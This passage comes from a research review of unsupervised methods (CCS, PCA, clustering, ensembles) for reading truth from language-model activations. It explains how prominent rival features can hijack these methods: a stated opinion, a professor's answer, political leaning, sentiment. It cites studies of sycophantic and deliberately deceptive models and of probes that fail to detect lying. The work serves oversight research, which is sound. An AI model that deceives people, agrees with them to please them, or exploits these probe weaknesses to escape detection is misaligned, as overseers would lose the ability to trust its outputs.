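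Half of the test passages were about companies, so a probe that tracked Alice's opinion would be right about the other topics and wrong about companies. To recognize such a probe, Farquhar and colleagues used only the other topics to decide which end of each direction meant "true".

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's answers about companies but still did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers on companies and the other topics alike. The two-feature model of training would produce this pattern if truth had a slightly larger scale than Alice's view. On this reading, the prompt raised Alice's view to just below truth in the ranking.

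The other models showed no such effect. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL gave correct answers with either prompt. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the distinction between companies and other topics was the second most prominent feature and could easily have been the first. Probes on T5-11B mostly detected whether a passage was about a company, even with the default prompt.

Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, none of their CCS runs followed Alice, and the top component classified every company passage correctly. Yet the prompt reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers on company passages from 96% to 39%. CCS is supposed to work this way, finding the right answers even when the model's output is misleading. Laurito and colleagues suspected that a 7-billion-parameter model represents Alice's implied view less cleanly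 than Chinchilla, which is ten times as large. The change in Mistral-7B's answers suggests that it did represent her view somewhere, but not prominently in the layer they probed.

### Three wordings of the same questions

The fourth experiment added no rival at all. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and asked whether a given answer was true or false. Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts:

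- The default prompt contained only the question, the answer and the request to judge it.
- The literal prompt first gave instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths.
- The professor prompt presented the same instructions as ones given to a "Professor Smith", whose responses followed.

The professor's text was copied word for word from earlier research to ensure that it was something people might naturally use. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, did poorly with the default prompt and better with the other two. The differences were less systematic in the T5 models.

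Laurito and colleagues found the results on TruthfulQA too variable to interpret and thought many of its questions were ambiguous. They repeated the experiment with CommonClaim, another dataset containing many misconceptions. The table gives accuracy on Mistral-7B in percent.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Top component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
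| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Model's own answers | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The labeled linear probe was equally accurate with all three prompts. The instructions didn't improve the model's own answers, but they changed how easily an unsupervised method could find the truth. With the right wording, the top component's accuracy came within two points of the labeled probe's. The clustering remedy made almost no difference because the prompts contained no inserted feature for it to remove.

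The professor's instructions may well improve accuracy because "true" in the default prompt might mean either literally true or commonly accepted. One could argue that a good method should depend on how clearly someone asks the question. Even so, someone has to know which wording makes the literal truth prominent, and comparing the accuracy of different wordings requires the labels that CCS was meant to replace. Where no one knows the right answers, a researcher could only guess that the professor's instructions help.

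Farquhar and colleagues pooled several wordings on their other datasets, instead of choosing one, and found no major effect. Pooling can only dilute rivals that belong to one wording, so a rival that comes from the questions themselves would remain.

### Do different methods find the same feature?

For the fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. If two methods have accuracies $p$ and $q$ and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on a share

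$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

of the questions. Two methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82%. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this in every case tested. Farquhar and colleagues took this as a sign that the consistency condition does little, and that later methods with different motivations may fall for the same prominent features.

This is weaker evidence than the other experiments provide. Some questions are harder than others, so two methods can make the same mistakes without having found the same feature. PCA on the differences also depends partly on consistency, because the variance it maximizes contains a consistency term, as Emmons showed. The inserted rivals are better evidence that the methods share a weakness, because PCA, k-means and CCS all followed Alice's stated opinion.

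### Are the rivals realistic?

Film reviews that end with "Banana" have to be made deliberately, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that such a feature was unlikely in a real dataset. Varma told Filan that the feature was so prominent partly because Chinchilla was a fairly weak model trained only to predict text. An unexpected word can disrupt such a model, which might then repeat "banana" instead of processing the review. He expected instruction-tuned models to be less susceptible to this.

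The results on T5-FLAN-XXL support him, so the random words are probably a poor guide to current assistants. The tests with opinions are harder to dismiss, because an assistant often has good reason to track what someone in the text believes, and even T5-FLAN-XXL's probes followed Alice's opinions when they were repeated enough. But those opinions were random and oddly insistent, and researchers didn't publish more realistic tests until 2026.

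Farquhar and colleagues conceded a separate objection, that probes which seem to follow Alice's stated opinion may only detect a repeated word. This makes no difference to the argument about prompts, because a probe for matching words isn't a truth probe either. It matters more for their further claim that probes will confuse a model's own knowledge with the beliefs of a character it simulates, because matching words don't involve beliefs.

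The implied opinion was a better test of that claim because the prompt contains no statement by Alice about the final passage for the answer to match. But the effect appeared in only one model, with one method and in about half of the runs. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped CCS would find those beliefs, but it produced many inconsistent probes with low accuracy. The possible reasons they listed included a bug, a model too weak to detect the pattern, and a mistaken hypothesis. The evidence that prompts can make a word or a repeated opinion more salient than truth is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can do the same for a character's unstated beliefs.

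Filan suggested that stricter consistency rules could exclude rivals like "Banana". For example, a probe that accepts both "A" and "A implies B" would also have to accept "B". Farquhar and colleagues agreed that such rules might exclude the most trivial distractors, but doubted that the rules would exclude a character's beliefs, which can be as consistent as the truth.

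## Is the direction of greatest variance the direction of truth?

Other features can have more variance than truth even on ordinary datasets, without artificially inserted words or opinions. Schouten and Bloem showed this by testing the largest principal components of the pair differences one at a time. They took activations from two places in each text, the answer word and the full stop after it. The table gives the percentage of questions that each component classified correctly in Llama-2-7B.

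| Dataset | Answer word, 1st component | Full stop, 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 56 | 52 | 56 | 94 | 55 |
| Spanish–English translations | 98 | 99 | 51 | 56 | 58 | 61 |
| Cities | 99 | 51 | 97 | 58 | 46 | 59 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 53 | 92 | 49 | 54 | 50 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 87 | 51 | 52 | 49 | 53 |

The first component gives mostly correct answers on all five datasets at the answer word, but at the full stop it is little better than guessing on three of them. The model still represents the answers at the full stop, but in the second component for cities and Amazon reviews and in the fourth for comparisons. The sentences, model and layer are the same, so moving one token to the right changes which feature has the most variance. Someone who looked at several components would still need labels to tell which one gives the correct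 answers.

CCS did much better than the top component at the full stop, with median accuracies of 98% on cities, 93% on Amazon reviews and 92% on comparisons. It evidently doesn't just follow variance, which agrees with Fry and colleagues' finding that CCS avoids directions whose two halves cancel poorly. Schouten and Bloem suspected that the top component was such a direction, with high overall variance but little relation to the contrast.

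### Contrast compared with total variance

Their remedy is to search directly for relative contrast consistency, in five steps:

1. Subtract the average from the "positive" activations and from the "negative" ones. Put the results in two matrices, $X^+$ and $X^-$, with the two halves of each pair in matching rows.
2. Add the matrices to get $C = X^+ + X^-$. Features that the halves share double in size, and features that are opposite cancel.
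3. Subtract them to get $D = X^+ - X^-$. Now the shared features cancel and the opposite ones double.
4. Stack the two original matrices into one, $X$, to measure how much the activations vary before any adding or subtracting.
5. Find the direction along which variance grows most from $X$ to $D$. It is also the direction along which variance shrinks most from $X$ to $C$.

The last step is an eigenvalue problem:

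$$\left(D^\top D - X^\top X\right) t_k = \mu_k\, t_k.$$

Its solutions $t_k$, called eigenvectors, are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\mu_k$ measures how much the variance grows along its direction. Let $x$ and $y$ be the readings of the two halves along one direction. Then the growth per pair is

$$E[(x-y)^2] - E[x^2] - E[y^2] = -2E[xy].$$

This is the consistency part of the formula that Emmons used to explain PCA on the differences, so the method is PCA without the confidence part. Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing the variances instead of subtracting them. The resulting ratio is 0 when the halves have identical readings, 1 when their readings are unrelated and 2 when they are exactly opposite.

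An invented example with three directions shows what the two scores correct. The table gives the value that each method tries to maximize.

| Direction | Readings of the two halves | PCA on the differences | Subtracting | Dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | unrelated, each with variance 9 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Truth | exactly opposite, ±2 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Rival | exactly opposite, ±3 | 36 | 18 | 2 |

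If the data contain only noise and truth, PCA picks out the noise, while both new scores pick out truth. When a rival is added, subtracting favors it over truth because the rival's scale is larger. Dividing removes the effect of scale, but truth, the rival and every mixture of the two then tie again, each with a score of 2. Relative contrast consistency therefore helps rule out features that cancel poorly, but it can't distinguish truth from a rival that cancels equally well.

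On the real datasets, both scores matched CCS wherever CCS was reliable. At the full stop, subtracting gave 99% accuracy on cities and 93% on both comparisons and Amazon reviews. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of CCS at the answer word ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 random starts. The method has no random start, so subtracting gave 82% every time and dividing gave 73%.

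### When sentiment comes before the right answer

The eigenvalues also rank all the directions, which lets a researcher compare the first with the second without labels. The first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest on Amazon reviews, but the values were closer together on SNLI and some other datasets, the same ones on which CCS was unreliable. Schouten and Bloem therefore treat a small gap as a warning that the pairs differ consistently in more than one feature.

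Schouten and Bloem followed up on this warning with COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday cause and effect. One question gives the premise "The bar closed" and asks whether the likelier cause is that it was crowded or that it was 3 AM. CCS usually did no better than guessing on COPA, and two eigenvalues stood out instead of one. To find out what the first direction represented, they read the questions with the most extreme values along it. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the text choosing "His guests went hungry" had a value of 3.2, and the text choosing "His guests were gracious" had a value of −2.3. Other questions also had high values for unpleasant events and low values for pleasant ones.

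The first direction was apparently sentiment. In a film review, sentiment is the same in both halves of a pair, so it cancels. In COPA, each half selects a different event, and when only one event is pleasant, the sentiment of the selected event changes between the halves just as truth does. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run, at 68%. So a feature other than truth came first here, although nobody had added one deliberately. The evidence that this feature is sentiment is informal, based on reading examples, and 70% is a modest score, but this is the kind of accident that Farquhar and colleagues warned about.

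A large gap is less informative than a small one, because it indicates that one feature dominates the contrast but not that the feature is truth. In the subtracting version, the eigenvalue grows with the square of the scale, so an opinion with three times the scale of truth would have nine times the eigenvalue. A dataset in which Alice's opinion had a much larger scale than truth would therefore pass the check easily.

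A small gap also doesn't always mean there is a rival, because truth can occupy several directions. Schouten and Bloem also compared four versions of each statement about a city, with the correct or the wrong country and with or without "not". The top three directions separated true statements from false ones, statements that would be true without "not" from those that would be false, and statements containing "not" from those without it.

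### Many accurate directions

Roger's twenty perpendicular CCS probes were nearly all as accurate as the first. If truth were one prominent direction and CCS had found it, removing that direction should have made the later probes inaccurate, but it had little effect. Roger then removed a different direction, the difference between the average activation of true statements and that of false ones, and the accuracy of both CCS and labeled probes fell to about 50%.

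Both results are possible at once. Suppose true texts score +0.2 and false texts −0.2 along each of 25 perpendicular directions, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Any one of these directions sorts about 98% of the texts correctly, and removing it leaves 24 more. Along the equal mixture of all 25, true texts score +1 and false texts −1 with the same amount of noise, so the difference between true and false texts produces 25 times as much variance there. Removing the mixture makes the averages of true and false texts the same in every direction, and no linear probe works. A probe can therefore be almost perfect while capturing only 4% of the variance that truth produces along its strongest direction, so high accuracy is not evidence that a probe has found that direction.

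Burns replied to Roger that the twenty directions might sort texts into true and false in roughly the same way, in which case he would count them as equivalent. He also saw the high accuracy of some random probes as evidence that truth is salient. His reply is fair for datasets on which all the probes agree, but probes that agree on one kind of question may disagree on another.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used labels to look for different truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B. They found five perpendicular directions that worked across definitions, facts, logic, fiction, ethics and several kinds of lying. After removing these general directions, they found others that were accurate on one kind of truth and close to chance on the rest. Probes trained on ordinary truths largely failed to detect when the model had changed its answer to please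 a user (AUROC of about 0.55). An unsupervised search on a narrow dataset could easily return one of the specialized directions, and its variance would not show how narrow it was.

### Easy features take up more room

Variance would still be a reasonable guide if the features a network relies on most accounted for more of the variance in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The trained networks got both properties right on every new list, so the activations just before the output had to support both equally well.

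In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to improve on the hard feature.

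Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features earlier. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. For instance, it can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Using several of these methods spreads the variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted all the input patterns relevant to it. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

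In a contrast pair, truth is usually the harder feature to compute. Judging whether an answer about a city is true requires recalling a fact and comparing it with the answer, while checking whether the answer repeats Alice's stated opinion only requires comparing words. If language models give more variance to features that are easier to compute, Alice's opinion would take up more variance than truth even when a model used both equally.

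The bias also appeared in transformers trained on letter sequences and simple grammars, but it has exceptions. Some image networks gave more variance to shape than to color, although they learned color first, and one combination of training methods slightly favored hard features. The networks studied were small and were trained to output every feature, whereas a language model may use truth much more, or much less, than a given rival feature.

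### Removing groups before measuring variance

If easy features tend to take up the most variance, one response is to remove them before probing. Laurito and colleagues tried to do this with cluster normalization, which normalizes groups of similar pairs separately. The clustering algorithm determines both the groups and their number, so a researcher doesn't have to know them in advance. They grouped only the training data, so the resulting probe had to work on test activations normalized in the usual way.

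The gains from cluster normalization depend on the rival feature and the probing method. When the prompt contained Alice's opinion, normalization raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 56% to 77%. The top component improved only from 68% to 69%, although it had gained 30 points in the test with random words. A probe trained with labels reached 85%.

Laurito and colleagues assumed that the averages contain no information about the right answer. They thought this held in practice but needed more study. On COPA, the assumption could fail in the same way as on film reviews. Grouping the averages by which of the two events is worse would remove the sentiment direction, but grouping them by which is likelier would remove the truth direction. Which grouping occurs depends on the variance of the averages, so the method still relies on variance at an earlier stage.

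### Changing a direction instead of measuring it

The variance of a model's activations doesn't show what the model does with them. A causal test changes an activation along one direction and checks whether the output changes as expected. Lampinen and colleagues ran this test on their two features. Moving the activations along either feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature in every case, and left its answers about the other feature unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature had much less variance than the easy one but controlled its own output just as fully.

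A test in a language model separates the two properties more sharply. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied how Llama-2-7B represents people's birth years. They replaced one person's reading along a direction with another person's, and measured how close the predicted decade of birth then came to the second person's. Their simplest probe, ordinary least squares, had the lowest error on the data it was trained on, but swapping along its direction changed nothing. The reason lies in the weight that such a probe gives to each principal component:

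$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the birth year}}{\text{variance of the component} + \lambda/n}.$$

$n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, which is zero for ordinary least squares. When a component barely varies, the denominator is tiny, so even an accidental covariance produces a large weight. With a suitable penalty, swapping along the probe's direction roughly halved the squared error in the predicted decade.

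The variance along the useful direction was 3.83, far above the 0.021 along the useless one but far below the 25,570 along the top principal component, with which the useful direction had little overlap. Emneby and colleagues concluded that variance cannot replace the causal test. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar pattern for labeled probes, whose accuracy rose as variance received more weight and then fell as the direction turned towards the top principal component.

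For truth itself, causal tests have given mixed results:

- In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), pushing activations along the difference between the averages of true and false statements reversed nearly all of the models' true-or-false labels, except in Qwen.
- In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a learned correctness direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a perpendicular one.
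- Ying and colleagues found that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most specialized truth directions slightly strengthened the preference for correct answers over wrong ones. The general direction slightly weakened it.
- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing either way along a correctness direction had similar effects, as one would expect if the push merely disturbed the model.

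Part of the disagreement may come from expecting the same direction to be best for both detecting a concept and changing the model's behavior. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) looked for the best direction for each purpose, testing truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best changed behavior was closer to the difference of averages than the direction that best detected the concept was. A probe direction's weak effect on behavior therefore doesn't prove that the probe detects the wrong feature.

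A strong effect on the output can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing a direction can activate a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but normally doesn't. This happens when the direction combines a part that varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but normally stays constant. Swapping readings along this direction changes the constant part too, so the output changes as if the model had been using the feature. In one of their examples, such a swap reduced the model's preference for one answer over another by 46.7%, while replacing the whole layer's output increased it by 8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes such effects in unmodified models on natural tasks, so researchers should compare the effect of changing one direction with that of replacing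 the whole activation.

With such controls, a causal test is better evidence than variance that a model uses a direction, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth, because a model that answers as Alice would must use its representation of her opinion. A stricter test changes how true a premise appears and checks whether the model's judgment of its consequences changes too. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), moving premises along a probe's direction partly determined where related statements fell on it. That result is hard to explain by a repeated word or a topic label, but a direction representing Alice's opinions could also produce it, since what she believes about a premise affects what she believes about its consequences.

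## Does salience override the question asked?

Farquhar and colleagues wrote prompts that made the rival features unusually prominent. The problem might go away if the prompt said clearly which feature the model should judge. Asking a question does change the activations. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on labeled statements with and without the question "Is the following correct?" before them. For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular, while differently worded questions gave similar directions. The question also helped probes transfer between tasks. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic generalized weakly to simple facts without a question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one.

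Those probes had correct labels, so the result doesn't show whether a question can make truth the most prominent feature. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested this on datasets in which two features compete and the prompt asks for one of them.

### The methods compared

These experiments used the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained only to predict text. The model had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning first.

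| Method | Labels used in training | How it scores a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | none | compares the model's probabilities for the two possible answer words |
| Random few-shot prompting | random ones | the same, after examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapped prompting | the model's own | the same, after examples that the model labeled in an earlier round |
| Random probe | none | projects the pair difference onto a random direction |
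| CCS | none | projects it onto the direction with the lowest CCS loss |
| Top component | none | projects it onto the direction of greatest variance |
| Easy-to-hard probe | correct ones for number comparisons | projects it onto the direction that separates true from false comparisons |
| Correct few-shot prompting | correct ones for the task | compares answer words after correctly labeled examples |
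| Supervised probe | correct ones for the task | projects the pair difference onto the direction that best fits the labels |

The last two methods are upper bounds, because they use labels that nobody would have in a real application. The easy-to-hard probe learns from statements that people can check and has to generalize to ones they can't. Canavan and colleagues also tried training it on more kinds of simple facts, but this made little difference in preliminary tests.

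### A professor's answer to a math problem

In the first experiment, each prompt gave a GSM8K problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. One modified version added the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. Canavan and colleagues call this feature sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people. Another version added exclamation points and other punctuation to a randomly chosen solution, and a third rewrote a randomly chosen solution in the past or future tense.

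The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation and within 2 points with the change of tense.

A 10-point loss in accuracy can mean that a method follows the professor on a third of the problems. Suppose the method is normally 80% accurate but adopts the professor's answer on a share $f$ of the problems. The professor is right half the time, so the method's accuracy falls by $(0.8 - 0.5)f$, which is 10 points when $f = 1/3$.

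Following the professor may be reasonable, because in ordinary text a professor's answer is evidence about the solution. A model might therefore become less sure of its own calculation, and the probe would correctly reflect its revised belief. If so, the probe hasn't failed to find what the model believes, but it still doesn't help someone who needs the right answer. This explanation also doesn't apply to punctuation, which is almost no evidence of whether a solution is correct.

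### Political statements and online comments

The second experiment used LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and an uncorrelated label for political stance. One prompt contained the claim that the statement was left-wing, and the other contained the claim that it was factually correct.

All the methods agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones when the prompt asked about politics, and all except the ensembles that combined many principal components still did when it asked about factual correctness. The probe trained on number comparisons also followed political leaning, although its training data contained no politics.

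The third experiment used Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments labeled for several kinds of incivility. When the prompt was about toxicity, the methods' answers mostly matched the toxicity labels. When it was about sexually explicit content, their answers still matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for explicit content, or better. The exception this time was bootstrapped prompting. This evidence is weaker than the result on LIAR because sexually explicit comments are presumably often toxic, so a method that correctly identified explicit comments would also match many of the toxicity labels.

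The LIAR result might reflect the model's political beliefs rather than salience. Suppose the model knows the facts behind 20% of the statements. If it guesses at random on the rest, a probe that read its opinions perfectly would agree with the factual labels 60% of the time and with the political ones 50% of the time, so ignorance alone wouldn't produce political answers. But if the model assumes that left-wing statements are true whenever it doesn't know, the same probe would still agree with the factual labels 60% of the time, but with the political ones 90% of the time.

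There is some evidence of such a bias. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) reported in their blog post about the same study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that bootstrapped prompting on Llama 3.1 70B came to label all politically liberal answers as correct, even though those answers were value judgments with no correct label. On LIAR, however, the ensembles of principal components agreed more with the facts than with politics. A biased opinion therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model's activations contain some factual information that the other methods missed.

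These results show that a clear question isn't enough to determine which feature a method finds. Questions may still have an effect, since each experiment compared only two short prompts in the same format. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a later study of seven kinds of failure to seek the truth, found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, was the only intervention that worked robustly across all seven. Bootstrapping helped with only one or a few. But the study measured models' behavior, and better behavior doesn't imply that truth has become the most prominent direction in the activations.

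### Measuring salience beforehand

Canavan and colleagues hypothesized that the professor's answer lowered accuracy more than punctuation or tense did because it was more salient to the model. But they based their salience ranking of the three features on how much each one lowered accuracy. They also inferred that political leaning is more salient than factual correctness from the fact that the methods found political leaning. Using these inferences to show that methods find the most salient feature would be circular, because whatever feature the methods found would count as the most salient.

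To avoid the circularity, one could measure salience before running any of the methods. Let $d$ be the difference between the normalized activations of a contrast pair. In the math experiment, let $f$ be $+1$ if the professor endorses the first solution and $-1$ if he endorses the second. When the two groups are equally large, the share of the variance that the feature explains is

$$S_f = \frac{\tfrac14\,\lVert \bar d_{f=+1} - \bar d_{f=-1} \rVert^2}{\text{total variance of } d},$$

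where $\bar d$ is a group's average difference. The same formula gives a share for truth if we group the pairs by which solution is correct. For example, if the total variance is 100, the professor's two averages lie 6 apart and truth's lie 2 apart, then the professor explains 9% of the variance and truth 1%. Even a meaningless grouping of $n$ pairs gives about $1/n$, or 0.2% for 500 pairs, so a researcher should subtract this amount.

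The hypothesis would then make testable predictions. Features with larger shares should lower accuracy more, and if a researcher gradually made the professor's remark more emphatic, unsupervised methods should switch to it at about the point where its share exceeds that of truth. Researchers would need to repeat the measurement in each layer, because Poulis and colleagues found that a similar ratio, the variance between true and false statements divided by the variance within each group, peaked in different layers for different tasks.

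A probe's accuracy doesn't depend on a feature's scale, so detecting a feature isn't enough to show that it is salient. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that labeled probes detected sycophancy with an AUROC above 0.90 in instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. But when the researchers trained a probe on agreement about facts and tested it on agreement about opinions, or the reverse, the AUROC fell by 0.22 to 0.30. In Gemma 3 12B, it fell by only 0.06 to 0.07. Agreement with people may therefore be several features in Llama, each with its own salience.

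Two further tests by Canavan and colleagues bear on whether variance explains their results. Cluster normalization, which Laurito and colleagues designed to remove prominent rivals, barely improved CCS or the top component when the prompt included the professor's answer. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that their scores had equal variance made performance worse. If the probes picked up the professor's answer only because of its greater variance, rescaling should have helped. But rescaling, like whitening, also amplifies noise, which could have outweighed the benefit.

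### Combining many directions

Truth may be among the hundred or so most prominent features even if it is not the most prominent. Canavan and colleagues therefore added up the scores from 128 or 256 directions, using either random probes or the largest principal components, and tried two rules for weighting the scores.

Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time, without using labels. Each probe gets a weight of $+1$ if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and $-1$ otherwise. This stops the probes from canceling out, but a simple calculation suggests that it also strengthens the most prominent feature. Each random probe puts a small positive or negative weight on every direction. If we add 128 probes with random signs, most of these weights cancel, and the total along any one direction is typically about 11 times a single probe's weight. But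 if one feature varies so much that it decides whether two probes agree, the rule gives all the probes the same sign along that feature. The total along it is then about 102 times a single probe's weight, or about nine times the total along other directions.

The rule has a different weakness with principal components. Scores along different components are uncorrelated by construction, so agreement will often be close to 50% and may provide little evidence about which sign is right.

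The other rule uses easy labels. It measures each direction's AUROC on the number comparisons and sets

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(\text{AUROC}_k - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(\text{AUROC}_j - 0.5)/0.1}}.$$

A direction that ranks the comparisons perfectly gets $e^5$ (about 148) times the weight of one that ranks them at random. Among 128 directions, a single perfect one receives 54% of the total weight if the rest are at chance. If that direction's AUROC on the easy task is only 0.7, its share falls to about 5.5%. A direction that ranks the comparisons in reverse contains the same information as a perfect one, but it gets almost no weight unless someone flips its sign first.

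Ensembles made from principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR, but not toxicity on Civil Comments. Ensembles of random probes still followed political leaning, as expected from the calculation above. The success on LIAR is limited, because an ensemble can agree more with the facts than with politics and still be wrong about many statements. Canavan and colleagues concluded that ensembles make the methods more robust to some rivals but don't solve the problem.

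### Adding easy labeled examples

The other remedy trains one probe with both the CCS loss on hard, unlabeled questions and a supervised loss on easy, labeled ones. CCS should find features that matter in the hard questions, and the labels should rule out features other than truth.

However, number comparisons contain no professor, so giving weight to the professor's answer doesn't increase a probe's loss on them. Training on their labels therefore favors truth but doesn't penalize this rival. In the earlier two-feature model of training, where the rival has three times the scale of truth, the labeled loss would need about 4.5 times the weight of the CCS loss for truth to grow as fast as the rival at the start. This assumes that truth has the same direction and scale in both datasets. A researcher without labels for the hard questions wouldn't know the ratio of the scales, so they couldn't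 tell which weighting to use. In the experiments, combining the two losses sometimes did better than either approach alone, but the resulting probes too followed political leaning on LIAR.

A comment under the January post by Shrivastava and colleagues had already warned that training on easy examples works poorly when the hard ones differ too much. Poulis and colleagues found this failure even without a rival feature. A probe trained to judge whether exactly two of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 when the list contained five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model represented some of the answers.

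Easy labels can also fail to specify the intended concept. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer that the game prescribes always match, so labels from those conversations can't determine which one a probe detects. On a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive every rival, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. Training on both kinds of conversation raised this to 1.000, but the second probe also had about twice as many examples. Because the prompt stated the secret bit, the second probe may also have detected just a copy of the input.

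This suggests a better set of easy examples, such as number comparisons accompanied by the answers of a professor who is wrong half the time. Training on the correct labels would penalize a probe for following the professor. This works only against rivals the researcher has thought of, and the probe would still have to generalize from simple comparisons to math problems.

Other studies from 2026 agree that transfer from easy labels is unreliable, but disagree about the reason:

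- Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths transferred to sycophantic lying much better in base models than in chat models. They concluded that later training had moved sycophancy away from other kinds of truth.
- *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes part of the poor transfer to differences in prompt format. With identical templates, probes restricted to the components that lying and sycophancy share reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma. The directions were similar but not identical.
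- In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), probes trained on correctness often followed the model's own later judgment when it conflicted with the right answer.
- *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that a probe trained on plain factual statements can struggle in chat conversations, which have a different format.

If Ying and colleagues are right, Canavan and colleagues' base model should have been a relatively favorable case for easy labels. The finding about the model's own judgment is less worrying for unsupervised elicitation, which aims to recover the model's best answers and can't correct its mistakes. But the finding does show that a probe can transfer well without detecting truth itself.

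### Failures without an answer key

Canavan and colleagues knew that their methods had followed political leaning because LIAR has labels for both features. Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where there are no such labels, for example to detect that an AI system has broken the law in a way people wouldn't notice. They warned that in such cases people might not discover that a method is inadequate until it fails catastrophically.

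The training loss can't reliably show whether a probe has found truth, since a rival can reach an equally low CCS loss. A probe's confidence may not help either. In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value judgments and measured what share of the variance in each method's scores came from the math. A share of 50% means the scores have the same distribution on both kinds of question, and a share near 100% means the confident scores are almost all on math. Every method without labels for the task had a share below 60%.

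Checking some answers by hand can also be misleading, since a probe for human beliefs would pass the check, like the human simulator in the diamond example. Jayabahu gives an extreme example from a simpler version of the game. Two probes on Llama 3.1 8B both classified every test conversation with an ally correctly. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

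The experiments depended on labels that a real application would lack. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer on which CCS performed best on the unmodified math problems. They also used labels to choose the better-scoring end of each unsupervised direction, which turns an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6. Without labels, a researcher might choose a worse layer or reverse all the answers, so the published results may be too optimistic.

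Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in use. One objection, from a commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post, is that developers may then add just enough training data to pass the latest test. Someone suggested in reply that a method would deserve more trust if it also passed new tests designed by other people.

A researcher can still check for known rivals without an answer key. The prompt shows which solution the professor endorsed, and the researchers chose his answers at random, so a truth probe should agree with him about half the time. A much higher rate would show that the probe had found his opinion instead. In real data, a professor is usually right, so frequent agreement could mean that the probe had found either his opinion or the truth. The check also works only for rivals that someone has thought of. *Generalizable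 Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists several that are easy to overlook, including answer length and cues in the question itself.

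## What would have to hold in stronger models

People can already answer the questions in most of these experiments. Burns and the Google DeepMind group disagree about whether a search for consistent, prominent features would still lead to the truth on questions that people can't answer.

### Burns's argument that few features resemble truth

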